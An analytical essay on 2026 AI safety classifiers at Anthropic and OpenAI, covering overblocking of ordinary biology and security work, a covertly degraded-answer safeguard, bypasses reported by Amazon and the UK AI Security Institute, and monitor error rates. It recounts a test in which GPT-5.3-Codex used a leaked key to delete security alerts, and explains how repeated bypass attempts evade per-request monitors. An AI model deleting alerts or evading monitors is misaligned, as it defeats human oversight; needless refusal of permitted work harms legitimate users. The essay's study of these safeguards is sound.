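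These results are consistent given the rules of the contests. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block and try another route, both of which skilled attackers would do. Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 behind its ordinary safeguards. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% a major weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

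By 9 June, Anthropic knew that experts could get something past the filter within hours, but it had no agreed way to decide how much a given bypass mattered.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Another safeguard caused trouble first. Anthropic worried that Fable 5 could speed up rival developers building equally powerful models without comparable precautions, so it restricted the model's help with the most advanced work on language models, such as designing the chips and systems used to train them.

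*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage that Anthropic has since replaced in the system card. Under this restriction, unlike the others, Fable 5 would keep answering but would answer less well, because Anthropic would alter the prompt or adjust the model's internal workings without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

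A filter can be easier to keep narrow if it is hidden. Users who learn of every block can reword a request until it passes, so a visible filter has to block a margin of requests around its target. Hiding the blocks makes the filter's edge harder to find, so the operator can use a smaller margin. This would be a reason to expect more false positives from a visible version. In its system card, Anthropic instead explained why it restricted the work at all: its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and a technical barrier would also stop developers who ignored the terms.

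A hidden filter makes its false positives harder to find, even if it produces fewer of them. At 0.03%, the safeguard would have affected about 300 requests in every million, and a researcher whose legitimate question was among them would not have known to complain. Saltzer and Schroeder counted on people to report wrongful refusals, but people won't report a refusal that they mistake for a poor answer. Other users would also have reason to suspect that any bad answer on a related subject was deliberate.

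Researchers who usually disagree with one another quickly objected to the policy, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering others, which would move the frontier forward and concentrate power. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* argued that the visible filters seemed very sensitive but were within Anthropic's rights, and that the hidden safeguard was the damaging part.

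Anthropic backed down a day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, and apologised. They warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers to respond to new threats. By 11 June, Anthropic had revised the system card and was openly sending flagged requests about frontier model development to an Opus model.

### Three weeks without the model

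On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

The controls required Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, in the United States and abroad. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Tightening the cybersecurity filter would not have helped Anthropic comply, because the order applied to foreign nationals regardless of what they asked.

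The suspension was a very broad response to a weak cybersecurity filter. According to Anthropic's launch figures, more than 95% of sessions triggered no safeguard. Even if Anthropic had tightened the filters enough to affect three times as many sessions, about 85% would still have run entirely on Fable 5. The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners, whom Anthropic had vetted and who were using it to defend critical systems. Anthropic had already lifted the filter for these partners, so they had no need to bypass it. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) links to a 15 June report that cybersecurity experts were urging the government to lift the ban.

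The order named only the two newest models, so users still had Opus 4.8 as the obvious replacement. In effect, the suspension extended the filter's fallback to every request, including those about recipes and tax law.

### The return, and the 99% figure

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day, with a new classifier trained on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

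That figure covers only one known technique. Engineers with the report can train a classifier on the technique and many variations of it, so we should expect a high catch rate, and it isn't an estimate of how well the filter handles unreported methods. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of tests, and a determined attacker can try many times. This hardly matters if Anthropic is right that the technique yields only routine defensive work.

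Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which the company itself categorizes as benign. It didn't say how much more often, and the launch figure of under 5% applies to the earlier filter.

This makes users' reports of falling benchmark scores hard to interpret. After 1 July, the filter could have sent more of a coding benchmark's tasks to Opus 4.8 or, if the developer hadn't set up the fallback, caused more of them to be counted as failures. Either would lower the score even though Fable 5 hadn't changed. Without a record of which requests the filter caught, such a report is unverified, both as evidence that Fable 5 got worse and as a measure of the new classifier's false positives.

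### Was the bypass serious?

Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor because weaker models could do the same work. It gave them the same problems and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If Anthropic is right, bypassing Fable 5's filter gave an attacker nothing they couldn't have got elsewhere.

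The benchmark scores make this plausible. Models differ least at finding weaknesses, and an exploit that Haiku 4.5 can write is an easy one. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in getting its banned product restored. It also doesn't say how much help the weaker models had, which matters because finding a vulnerability in a large program is harder than confirming one in a few lines where a researcher already knows it is.

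A larger gap in the evidence is that the technique's output may not show the most it could produce, since researchers who want to demonstrate a bypass may stop at a simple example. Even if weaker models can match that example, the same prompts might still work on a harder target, where Fable 5's underlying model is far ahead. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no ability unique to its most powerful models. To settle this, testers would have to try the technique on vulnerabilities that only those models can exploit and publish how often it worked.

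The government's reasoning is known mainly through Anthropic, so it's hard to judge how much of this it considered. Still, a short pause to investigate would have been defensible. Anthropic had released a model that produced working Firefox exploits ten times as often as its predecessor, and relied on a filter to keep that ability from the public. Three days later, officials had a report that the filter had failed. Nobody could yet know whether the failure was narrow, and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models came from two weeks of work.

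The length of the pause and the inclusion of Mythos 5 are harder to defend. The eventual outcome is also puzzling because, according to Anthropic, researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old filter was that strong, the ban and its end can't be fully explained by a weak filter and the addition of one classifier. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about bypasses, and computing power for joint research, which may have mattered as much as the classifier.

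The two sides had no common measure, and Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a bypass from 0 to 4 by adding up scores for four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0 regardless of its other scores. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon report would seem to rate a 0.

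The scale would give a company and a government something definite to argue about. But it measures how much an attacker gains compared with using other tools, and making that comparison took two weeks in June. Anthropic commits to starting preliminary countermeasures against the worst bypasses as soon as it has confirmed their severity. The proposal doesn't specify when a company should take a model offline, or what should happen while the severity is unknown. An AI company with a doubtful filter would still have to negotiate, without the 72-hour deadline and the rule for what follows that a nuclear plant has when an instrument is in doubt.

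### Where blocked defenders go

Overblocking may also undermine the filter's purpose. A security engineer who can't get help from Fable 5 still has vulnerabilities to fix, and may turn to a model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's own comparison supports this objection, because it lists several other models that can do the work.

Anthropic directs some of these people to Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes safeguards for users it has checked. It also planned a broader program of trusted access to Mythos 5. A defender who moves to OpenAI may be rerouted in a similar way, as discussed later. One who moves to a model with few safeguards will face no blocks but may have a less capable assistant. Anthropic will also no longer see that defender's traffic, which matters because it keeps 30 days of Fable 5 traffic partly to detect new bypasses and correct false positives.

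Attackers can also switch to other models, which limits what the margin achieves. If another model will readily find a given vulnerability, blocking the request on Fable 5 inconveniences a defender and barely delays an attacker. In that case, the margin is useful only as a buffer against bypasses that reach something more dangerous. But attackers have no alternative for exploits that only a Mythos-class model can write, so blocking those does protect people. Attackers' ability to switch models is therefore a reason to narrow the margin, but a weak reason to remove the filter.

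The number of defenders who have left is unknown. Complaints on social media show that the filter annoyed people, but not that they switched. The June suspension, which was justified on security grounds, probably displaced far more users than the filter did because it affected everyone at once.

### Source code and compiled programs

Anthropic loosened the filter on 1 September, when it released an improved model, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Fable 5.1 System Card* (2026) says that the model lets anyone search for vulnerabilities in *source code*, the text that programmers write, but still blocks searches of compiled programs, the form in which users usually receive software. Defenders normally have the source code for their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled program.

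This rule is better than the one from July because a classifier can usually tell whether a file is source code by looking at it, whereas nobody can tell from a request whether other models would have found the same weakness. Even when applied correctly, the new rule can still help attackers, who can read the source code of open-source software, and hinder defenders, who sometimes have to examine compiled programs from a supplier. Anthropic openly accepts the second problem. If the Amazon researchers worked from source code, much of what they needed a bypass for in June became available to everyone less than three months later.

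In a test on real traffic from older Claude models, the new filter also blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's filter did at launch. A language model classified which sessions were purely defensive, so the result depends on how accurate that classification was. Fable 5.1 still blocks more defensive coding than Claude Opus 5, a less powerful model released over the summer. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because its abilities had grown again. Without safeguards, the underlying model produced a working Firefox exploit in 98% of attempts.

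In June, Anthropic described the fallback for flagged requests as the most recent Opus model, which was then Opus 4.8. By September the most recent was Opus 5, which produced working Firefox exploits in 52% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 still sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't give a reason, but the choice makes sense, because a fallback that improved with every release would soon be able to do what the filter is meant to prevent.

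## Claude Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic's cybersecurity filter blocked dangerous requests and some harmless ones similar to them. Its biology filter was much broader. Anthropic later wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked". Questions from patients, schoolchildren and virologists alike went to the weaker Opus 4.8. For anyone with a biology question, this was nearly the same as disabling the capability, although a classifier still had to decide which requests were about biology.

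### Why Anthropic blocked the whole subject

Anthropic concluded from its tests that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, including by giving them abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. It also cited the 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies said that several countries probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs.

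Its classifier couldn't yet tell such requests from legitimate research, which often involves the same work. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A weapons maker can therefore present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

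Blocking the whole subject mostly avoids that problem. A classifier can recognise a question about biology more easily than it can determine whether the answer would help make a weapon. A cover story about vaccine research won't get past a filter that blocks real vaccine research. But an attacker might disguise the biology itself, for instance as a programming problem, and Anthropic's announcement includes no estimate of how often that would work.

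### The narrower filter of 2025

Anthropic had taken a different approach a year earlier, in May 2025, when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections alongside Claude Opus 4, as IntuitionLabs notes. These are stricter safeguards in the company's safety policy, covering both the use of a model and the security of the model itself. Anthropic activated them because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was capable enough to need them, although it hadn't established that it was.

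The filter that came with them was narrow. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses rather than block them all. Anthropic also removed users who kept trying to get past the safeguards and paid people to report universal bypasses. By the time of the article, it had fixed one and paid the researcher who reported it $25,000. Anthropic exempted some users from the classifiers after checking that their organisations were legitimate, followed its policies and had good information security.

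In 2025 Anthropic was unsure whether its model was dangerous, so it switched on protections it might not have needed. By June 2026 it believed its model was dangerous and doubted whether the classifier was precise enough. A narrow filter deliberately lets some harmful requests through, and these matter more when the model can answer them better. This is a good reason to widen a filter as models improve, but it doesn't show that the filter has to cover questions about caterpillars.

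### Blocking biology or holding back the model

Anthropic says the alternative was to hold back the whole model until its safeguards had improved much further, which would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It made this argument in August, by which time it knew how long the first round of improvements had taken. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and the improved biology filter reached Anthropic's own apps on 6 August. Export controls kept the model offline for nearly three weeks of that time. Waiting for the improved filter would therefore have left everyone else without Fable 5 for about 40 more days.

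Releasing Fable 5 with biology blocked was clearly more useful than not releasing it. Biologists could use Opus 4.8 either way, so they would have gained nothing from a delay, and most other users got the new model with little interference.

Safety is harder to assess, because holding the model back would have ruled out misses. Anthropic describes the possible harm from misuse in biology as catastrophic, so its argument holds only if the broad filter has a very low miss rate. The announcement doesn't report that rate. The filter's breadth makes a low rate plausible, but an operator making this argument should be able to show test results.

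Anthropic could also have reduced the burden on biologists by giving vetted researchers access from the start, as it did for organisations defending critical software, while keeping the public filter just as broad. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company had enrolled the first participants in such a program by late August, eleven weeks after the launch.

### Rewriting the filter's rules

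Anthropic describes how it narrowed the filter over several weeks:

1. It rewrote the classifier's *constitution*, a collection of rules that separate the content to block from the content to allow. The new rules set out harmless uses in detail.
2. It asked a range of experts, inside and outside the company, to comment on the changes.
3. It prepared new training data based on the revised rules.
4. It retrained the classifier.
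5. It checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, while allowing more harmless requests.

In a hypothetical example, a revised rule might let Fable 5 explain a patient's raised liver enzymes but still send questions about liver toxins to the weaker model. The two subjects share many terms, so a classifier that has learned to react to those terms needs examples of both subjects before it can tell them apart.

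Retraining a classifier changes its scores, so unlike moving a threshold, it can reduce both false alarms and misses. Anthropic's diagram of the update shows the filter's boundary moving closer to the dangerous content, which on its own would weaken the filter. But Anthropic also says the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Outsiders would need the miss rates from before and after the update to tell which effect was larger.

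Rewriting the rules to permit more uses also gives attackers new ways to disguise dangerous requests. The launch filter blocked real homework, so it would also have blocked a dangerous request posing as homework. Once the rules allow homework, that request may get through. Repeating the tests from June would miss this weakness, so testers have to write dangerous requests that imitate each newly permitted use. Anthropic says it requires its classifiers to withstand attempts to bypass them, but the announcement includes no results from such attempts on the new version.

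For a while the filter also depended on where customers bought the model. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the update as live in the company's own apps and developer platform on 6 August, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow.

### What fell by 85%

In Anthropic's own testing across its products, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, its 1 September announcement of the next model, the company instead said that the filter triggers 85% less often on *harmless* requests about elementary biology and medicine.

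The two descriptions could imply very different filters. Suppose that of every 100 biology requests blocked at launch, 60 were elementary or medical questions and 40 were professional research. If the 85% reduction applies only to the elementary and medical questions, 9 of those blocks remain along with all 40 research blocks, and the total falls by about half, to 49. If it applies to all biology requests, only 15 blocks remain, so at least 25 of the 40 research requests now get through.

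Anthropic says that Fable 5 still blocks professional research. If it blocks nearly all such research, the August description implies that research made up at most about 15% of the blocks at launch. That is plausible, because many more people ask about their symptoms than design proteins. It would also mean that Anthropic now considers most of the requests blocked at launch safe to answer.

Neither description shows how many harmful requests get through. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the launch filter stopped 100,000 biology requests a week, including 20 from people planning harm, and that the updated filter stops 15,000. Fallbacks have fallen by 85% either way, but the filter is as safe as before if it still stops all 20 harmful requests and much worse if it stops only 10.

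Anthropic could settle this by running both versions of the classifier on the same set of dangerous requests and publishing how many the old one caught but the new one missed. It could keep the requests private to avoid helping attackers.

### A stronger fallback

Blocked users also got better answers by August because Anthropic had changed the fallback model. In June, it sent flagged biology requests to Opus 4.8. By the time of the update, it was sending them to Opus 5, though it didn't make the same upgrade for cybersecurity. Legitimate users therefore lost less when the filter flagged them by mistake, but attackers it caught also got help from a better model.

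Anthropic's justification is that Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and can't help a malicious user as much. That only compares the two models, and a model weaker than Fable 5 can still be dangerous.

The difference between the two lines of models can also shrink quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores for designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target. Mythos 5.2, released in November, scored 85.1%. Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%, higher than the earlier Mythos 5.1 at 79.1%. The test measures a skill used in drug discovery, not weapon-making, but that skill is part of the molecular design that Fable blocks. If Anthropic sent those requests to an unrestricted Opus 5.5, the filter would hold back very little. Anthropic has avoided this so far; flagged biology requests still went to Opus 5 in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos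 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### Researchers' complaints

Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash when it emerged that questions about biological and chemical research would go to an older model. The complaints resumed when Fable 5 came back in July. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* collected posts from users whose questions about butterflies and mitochondria triggered the filter. Derya Unutmaz, a physician, posted a screenshot of Fable 5 seeming to refuse to list the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research, and wrote that he wouldn't waste any more time on it.

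Screenshots are usually poor evidence of how often a filter makes mistakes, because people post the most absurd examples. These screenshots are more reliable than most because Anthropic admits that the filter blocked almost everything.

*Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* (2026), a guest post by an anonymous biologist, complains that the filter stopped questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist also thinks a history of interest in biology could plausibly be enough to get every request refused. Something like this could happen because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its stored memory of the user, so a person can trigger the filter with text they didn't type. After a fallback, the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back, and the filter may trigger again if the original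 question is still in the conversation.

The biologist's larger worry is that governments may respond to Anthropic's strong public claims about biological danger by imposing similar restrictions on every model, which could slow research into new treatments for decades. The biologist argues that Anthropic makes these claims with little public evidence of competence in biology.

A user asking about mitochondria lost little, because Opus 4.8 can explain them well, but a researcher designing a drug lost much more. Anthropic had two outside organisations test proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets. Nearly half of the designs bound to their targets, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field. Fable still blocks this kind of work. The August update therefore removed the most common blocks but left the ones that hurt users most, so an 85% fall in the number of fallbacks doesn't mean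 that researchers recovered 85% of what they had lost.

Anthropic replied that it knew the block would frustrate legitimate users but judged the possible harm from misuse too great. It promised to keep reducing false positives and to give researchers another way to access its best models. In late August it offered scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project, though biologists and chemists could use them only on Opus-class models.

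*Review of the CB risk determination* also objects that Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 falls short of its next level of chemical and biological risk rests largely on subjective evidence. It adds that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of these risks, although it had given outsiders a near-final model to test for other risks. The biologist suspects that Anthropic overstates the danger, while the review raises the opposite worry, that Anthropic's tests may not bring out everything the model can do. An independent assessment would help address both concerns.

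### The Life Sciences Verification Program

After the August update, Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic doesn't count these blocks as errors. A vaccine researcher's question about a virus is dual-use, so the filter is supposed to block it, however good the researcher's intentions. The help page lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but the rate would be much higher if blocks like the researcher's counted as false positives. Anthropic charges for biology requests that the filter stops before the model answers, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, and it cites the low false-positive rate to justify the charge. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests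 stopped at the same point.

Better classifiers can't remove all these blocks, because a vaccine researcher and a weapons maker can send the same question. Telling them apart requires information that isn't in the request, and Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gets some of it by checking who is asking. Approved professionals can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards designed for research and development, while the other safeguards stay on.

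Anthropic developed the program's access to Mythos with the US government. The program was invitation-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs, and Mythos 5.1 was available at the time only to a set of US organisations. By 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the program as recently expanded and open to applications from organisations doing biomedical research.

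Vetting users introduces other errors. Anthropic could approve somebody who lies about their work, or turn away a capable researcher without the backing of an established institution. An honest laboratory could also lose control of its account. The 2025 exemptions at least addressed stolen accounts by considering an organisation's information security. Anthropic also keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor safety, so it can look for misuse after approving a user. Outsiders can't yet judge how well the vetting works, because Anthropic's descriptions of the program include no figures for wrongful approvals or refusals.

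Anthropic also has a conflict of interest. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the company has built a laboratory for physical experiments, plans to run its own drug programs and bought a biotechnology startup for about $400 million in stock. Anthropic is therefore deciding which other drug developers can use its best model. A spokesperson said the laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery, and the company has an obvious commercial reason to sell access widely. Even so, applicants would have more reason to trust a refusal if someone outside the company could review it.

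### Fewer blocks on a stronger model

Anthropic narrowed the filter again when it released Fable 5.2 in November. In early testing on Anthropic's own products, biology blocks fell by about 40% compared with Fable 5.1. If this figure and the earlier 85% drop measured the same thing, 100 biology blocks at launch would have become 15 in August and 9 in November. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, and a published miss rate would let others check that claim.

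The underlying model had meanwhile become more useful to biologists. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's safety report on an exercise in which teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biological tasks. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without the model, compared with 8.4 days for results produced with Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was often wrong about how new its ideas were.

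Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the company's second capability threshold for biological weapons. Zvi agrees but wants Anthropic to explain what result would have changed its mind. The same question applies to the filter, because Anthropic is allowing more biology requests while the underlying model improves. Unless it states in advance what result would make it tighten the filter again, it will have to decide after seeing the scores, with a product ready to launch.

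## OpenAI's cyber safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic's tests had convinced the company that Fable 5 was dangerous, so its doubts were about the model's filters. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026, it wasn't sure that the model was good enough at hacking to need special safeguards, and it was still calibrating the classifiers those safeguards relied on. It had no such doubt about the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. It let the public use Astra but limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

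### High, Critical and "cannot rule out"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, uses two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI defines them for cybersecurity as follows:

| Level | What the model can do | When OpenAI requires safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Before release |
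| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | During development as well as before release |

No test directly measures whether a model would make large hacking campaigns easier, so OpenAI uses *canary thresholds*, which are scores on simpler tests that any High model should reach. Missing one rules out High. If a model reaches them all, OpenAI can't rule out High and applies the safeguards, though the model may still fall short of High because the tests are easier than real attacks. Anthropic reasoned the same way when it activated its ASL-3 protections in 2025.

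This practice avoids a long argument about the model's exact level while the model is in use. It works best when unnecessary safeguards place little burden on users, but some of OpenAI's burden developers considerably. The canary thresholds also become less informative as models improve. Once every new model passes the tests, OpenAI can't rule out High for any of them and needs harder tests to tell them apart.

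### The evidence for High

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports mixed results. The model did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, at professional hacking puzzles. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, it scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts in 102 and could easily be due to chance.

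The clearest gain was on the Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. One success in 16 tries counted as a solution, so the score measures what the model can do at its best. In one scenario it ultimately failed, the model set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. The model then found a key in a log, used it to enter the alert system, and deleted the alerts. OpenAI had exposed the key by mistake, and similar attempts failed after the company fixed the problem.

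Irregular, a security company that tested a near-final version, saw less of a change. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's challenges that require planning a multi-stage attack. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the model as "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and the High rating as a conservative posture. OpenAI never claimed to have proved that the model was High, so these findings don't contradict it. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, left out that qualification when he publicly called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

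OpenAI was less cautious about its own use of the model. According to the system card, it meant to require safeguards for internal use only when a model had both High cyber ability and *long-range autonomy*, the ability to pursue a goal unaided for a long time. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, but it also had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes. OpenAI had treated hacking ability as present because it couldn't rule it out, but it didn't apply the same caution to autonomy, which it treated as absent despite being unable to measure it well. It monitored internal use only after the fact, which it acknowledged would not prevent harm.

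### The monitor's error rates

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful actions, such as stealing passwords, and to give only limited help with high-risk dual-use work, such as complex exploits. A separate monitor checks conversations in two stages, much like Anthropic's filter. A fast classifier picks out cybersecurity content, and a slower reasoning model classifies it as high-risk, harmful or neither.

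OpenAI set the first classifier's threshold to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content in a sample representing real traffic. Up to a tenth of such content could therefore pass without reaching the reasoning model, though an obvious attack is presumably easier to recognise than the average request. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on difficult examples labelled by experts, including attacks that had fooled an earlier version:

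| What the monitor read | Share of high-risk or harmful content caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

On these examples, about three in four flagged answers should have passed. The rates could be better or worse in ordinary use, where most requests are easier to judge but far fewer are harmful. OpenAI says it accepted low precision to catch more dangerous content, so the monitor has a deliberate safety margin of unknown size. OpenAI also acknowledges that false positives add to its reviewers' work and can delay the detection of malicious users.

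Hired testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the monitor on earlier models. They found six complete universal bypasses and 132 cases in which it failed to block something it should have. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote a single-message bypass in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries at each request, it got prohibited answers to 78% of a test set. OpenAI launched the model anyway, reasoning that such bypasses are hard to find, that account monitoring would still catch people who used them, and that it could fix any that became public.

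A simple calculation shows how the two doubts combine. Let *q* be the chance that the model really has High abilities, *m* the monitor's miss rate, and *L* the damage a harmful request does if the model has those abilities and the monitor misses it. The expected damage per harmful request is

$$q \times m \times L$$

If *q* is one half, proof that the model was High would only double this figure. But raising the miss rate from 1% to the 22% measured on the difficult prompts would multiply it by 22. Treating a model as High when it may not be therefore introduces a fairly small error compared with the very large one that could come from trusting a filter that may not be reliable.

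### Requests rerouted to GPT-5.2

On launch day, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that safeguards might affect developers and security professionals "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers". OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for users of its coding agent Codex, says the classifiers sent suspicious traffic to an older model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic". So OpenAI openly launched with an unverified threshold and planned to calibrate it on real users.

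Within a week, people with no obvious connection to hacking were losing access to the new model. In *Ask HN* (2026), a developer describes Codex suddenly slowing down on the afternoon of 12 February. They turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. They later wrote that the problem had come back even though they had verified their identity. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user accused the company of taking the model back from people through false cybersecurity triggers. The user quoted a notice that told people to verify their identity to regain access and said OpenAI planned to add notifications throughout Codex.

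OpenAI partly explains in its documentation why users weren't told about rerouting. Only the latest test version of the command-line program displayed a notice, and the other versions were due to follow within days. The notices seem to have been unfinished, whereas Anthropic hid its safeguard for Fable 5, but in both cases users couldn't report errors they didn't know about.

The documentation doesn't give a cause for the wave of complaints or the number of people affected. Some users blamed a bug that had wrongly flagged accounts and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed. If they were right, the fault may have been in the software around the threshold rather than the threshold itself, and testing the classifier alone would not have revealed it. OpenAI's "very small portion" was also a forecast for all traffic, so it could have been correct even if a large share of security engineers were affected.

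It is also unclear how much the rerouting protected anyone. Of the 11 Cyber Range scenarios that OpenAI ran on both models, GPT-5.2 solved seven and GPT-5.3-Codex solved ten. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.3-Codex, scoring 100% against 86% on simulated network attacks and 80% against 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Irregular ran the models in different software, so these gaps may not be real. Even so, an attacker rerouted to GPT-5.2 seems to have lost little capability, whereas one rerouted from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would have been about a tenth as likely to produce a working Firefox exploit. Honest developers lost more, because GPT-5.2 was weaker at the programming they were doing.

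### From a flagged request to a flagged account

OpenAI also counts flags for each account, and repeated flags can lead to a warning, a restriction, or a ban. The AI Security Institute's bypass shows why a company would do this. It succeeded on 78% of requests within 200 tries. If all the requests were equally hard and each try had the same chance of working, that chance would be only about 0.75%. A filter that judged every request separately would stop more than 99% of the tries, but an attacker who kept trying would still usually get through. Counting flags lets the company stop that attacker well before the 200th try, provided the monitor flags the failed tries.

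With the same counting, a monitor that rarely misjudges single requests can still often misjudge users. As an invented example, suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, its errors are independent, and five flags in a week restrict the account.

| Harmless requests a week | Expected false flags | Chance of a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | about 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 97% |

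If a restriction applies to the whole account, the heavy user's ten wrong flags affect all of their later requests. Real errors also aren't independent, because someone who maintains login software will keep sending the kind of request that the monitor wrongly flags. A monitor can therefore classify 99% of requests correctly and still wrongly flag almost everyone who uses the model heavily for such work.

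Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, collected reports of this from OpenAI's public issue tracker. Developers had triggered the classifier by handling browser cookies, debugging software containers and preparing a machine-learning competition entry. One said they had only been tidying the interface of their own program. Someone replying for OpenAI thanked them and said the report would help tune the classifier. A later post by Vaughan (2026), published in July, listed more complaints, mostly from security and infrastructure staff. One was that GPT-5.6's classifiers had made the Codex app unusable for defensive security work. The lists show which kinds of work are affected but not how often, since people without problems don't file reports.

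In February, OpenAI planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on single requests, but with GPT-5.6 it still used both, with milder consequences. According to an OpenAI help page, a high volume of requests that look risky can trigger extra checks on everything an account sends to the two larger GPT-5.6 models, including requests unrelated to security or biology. The checks are temporary, but new flags can extend them. They delay an answer instead of automatically replacing the model. This fixes the worst part of the February episode, because users know what is happening and can choose whether to wait or retry with a weaker model.

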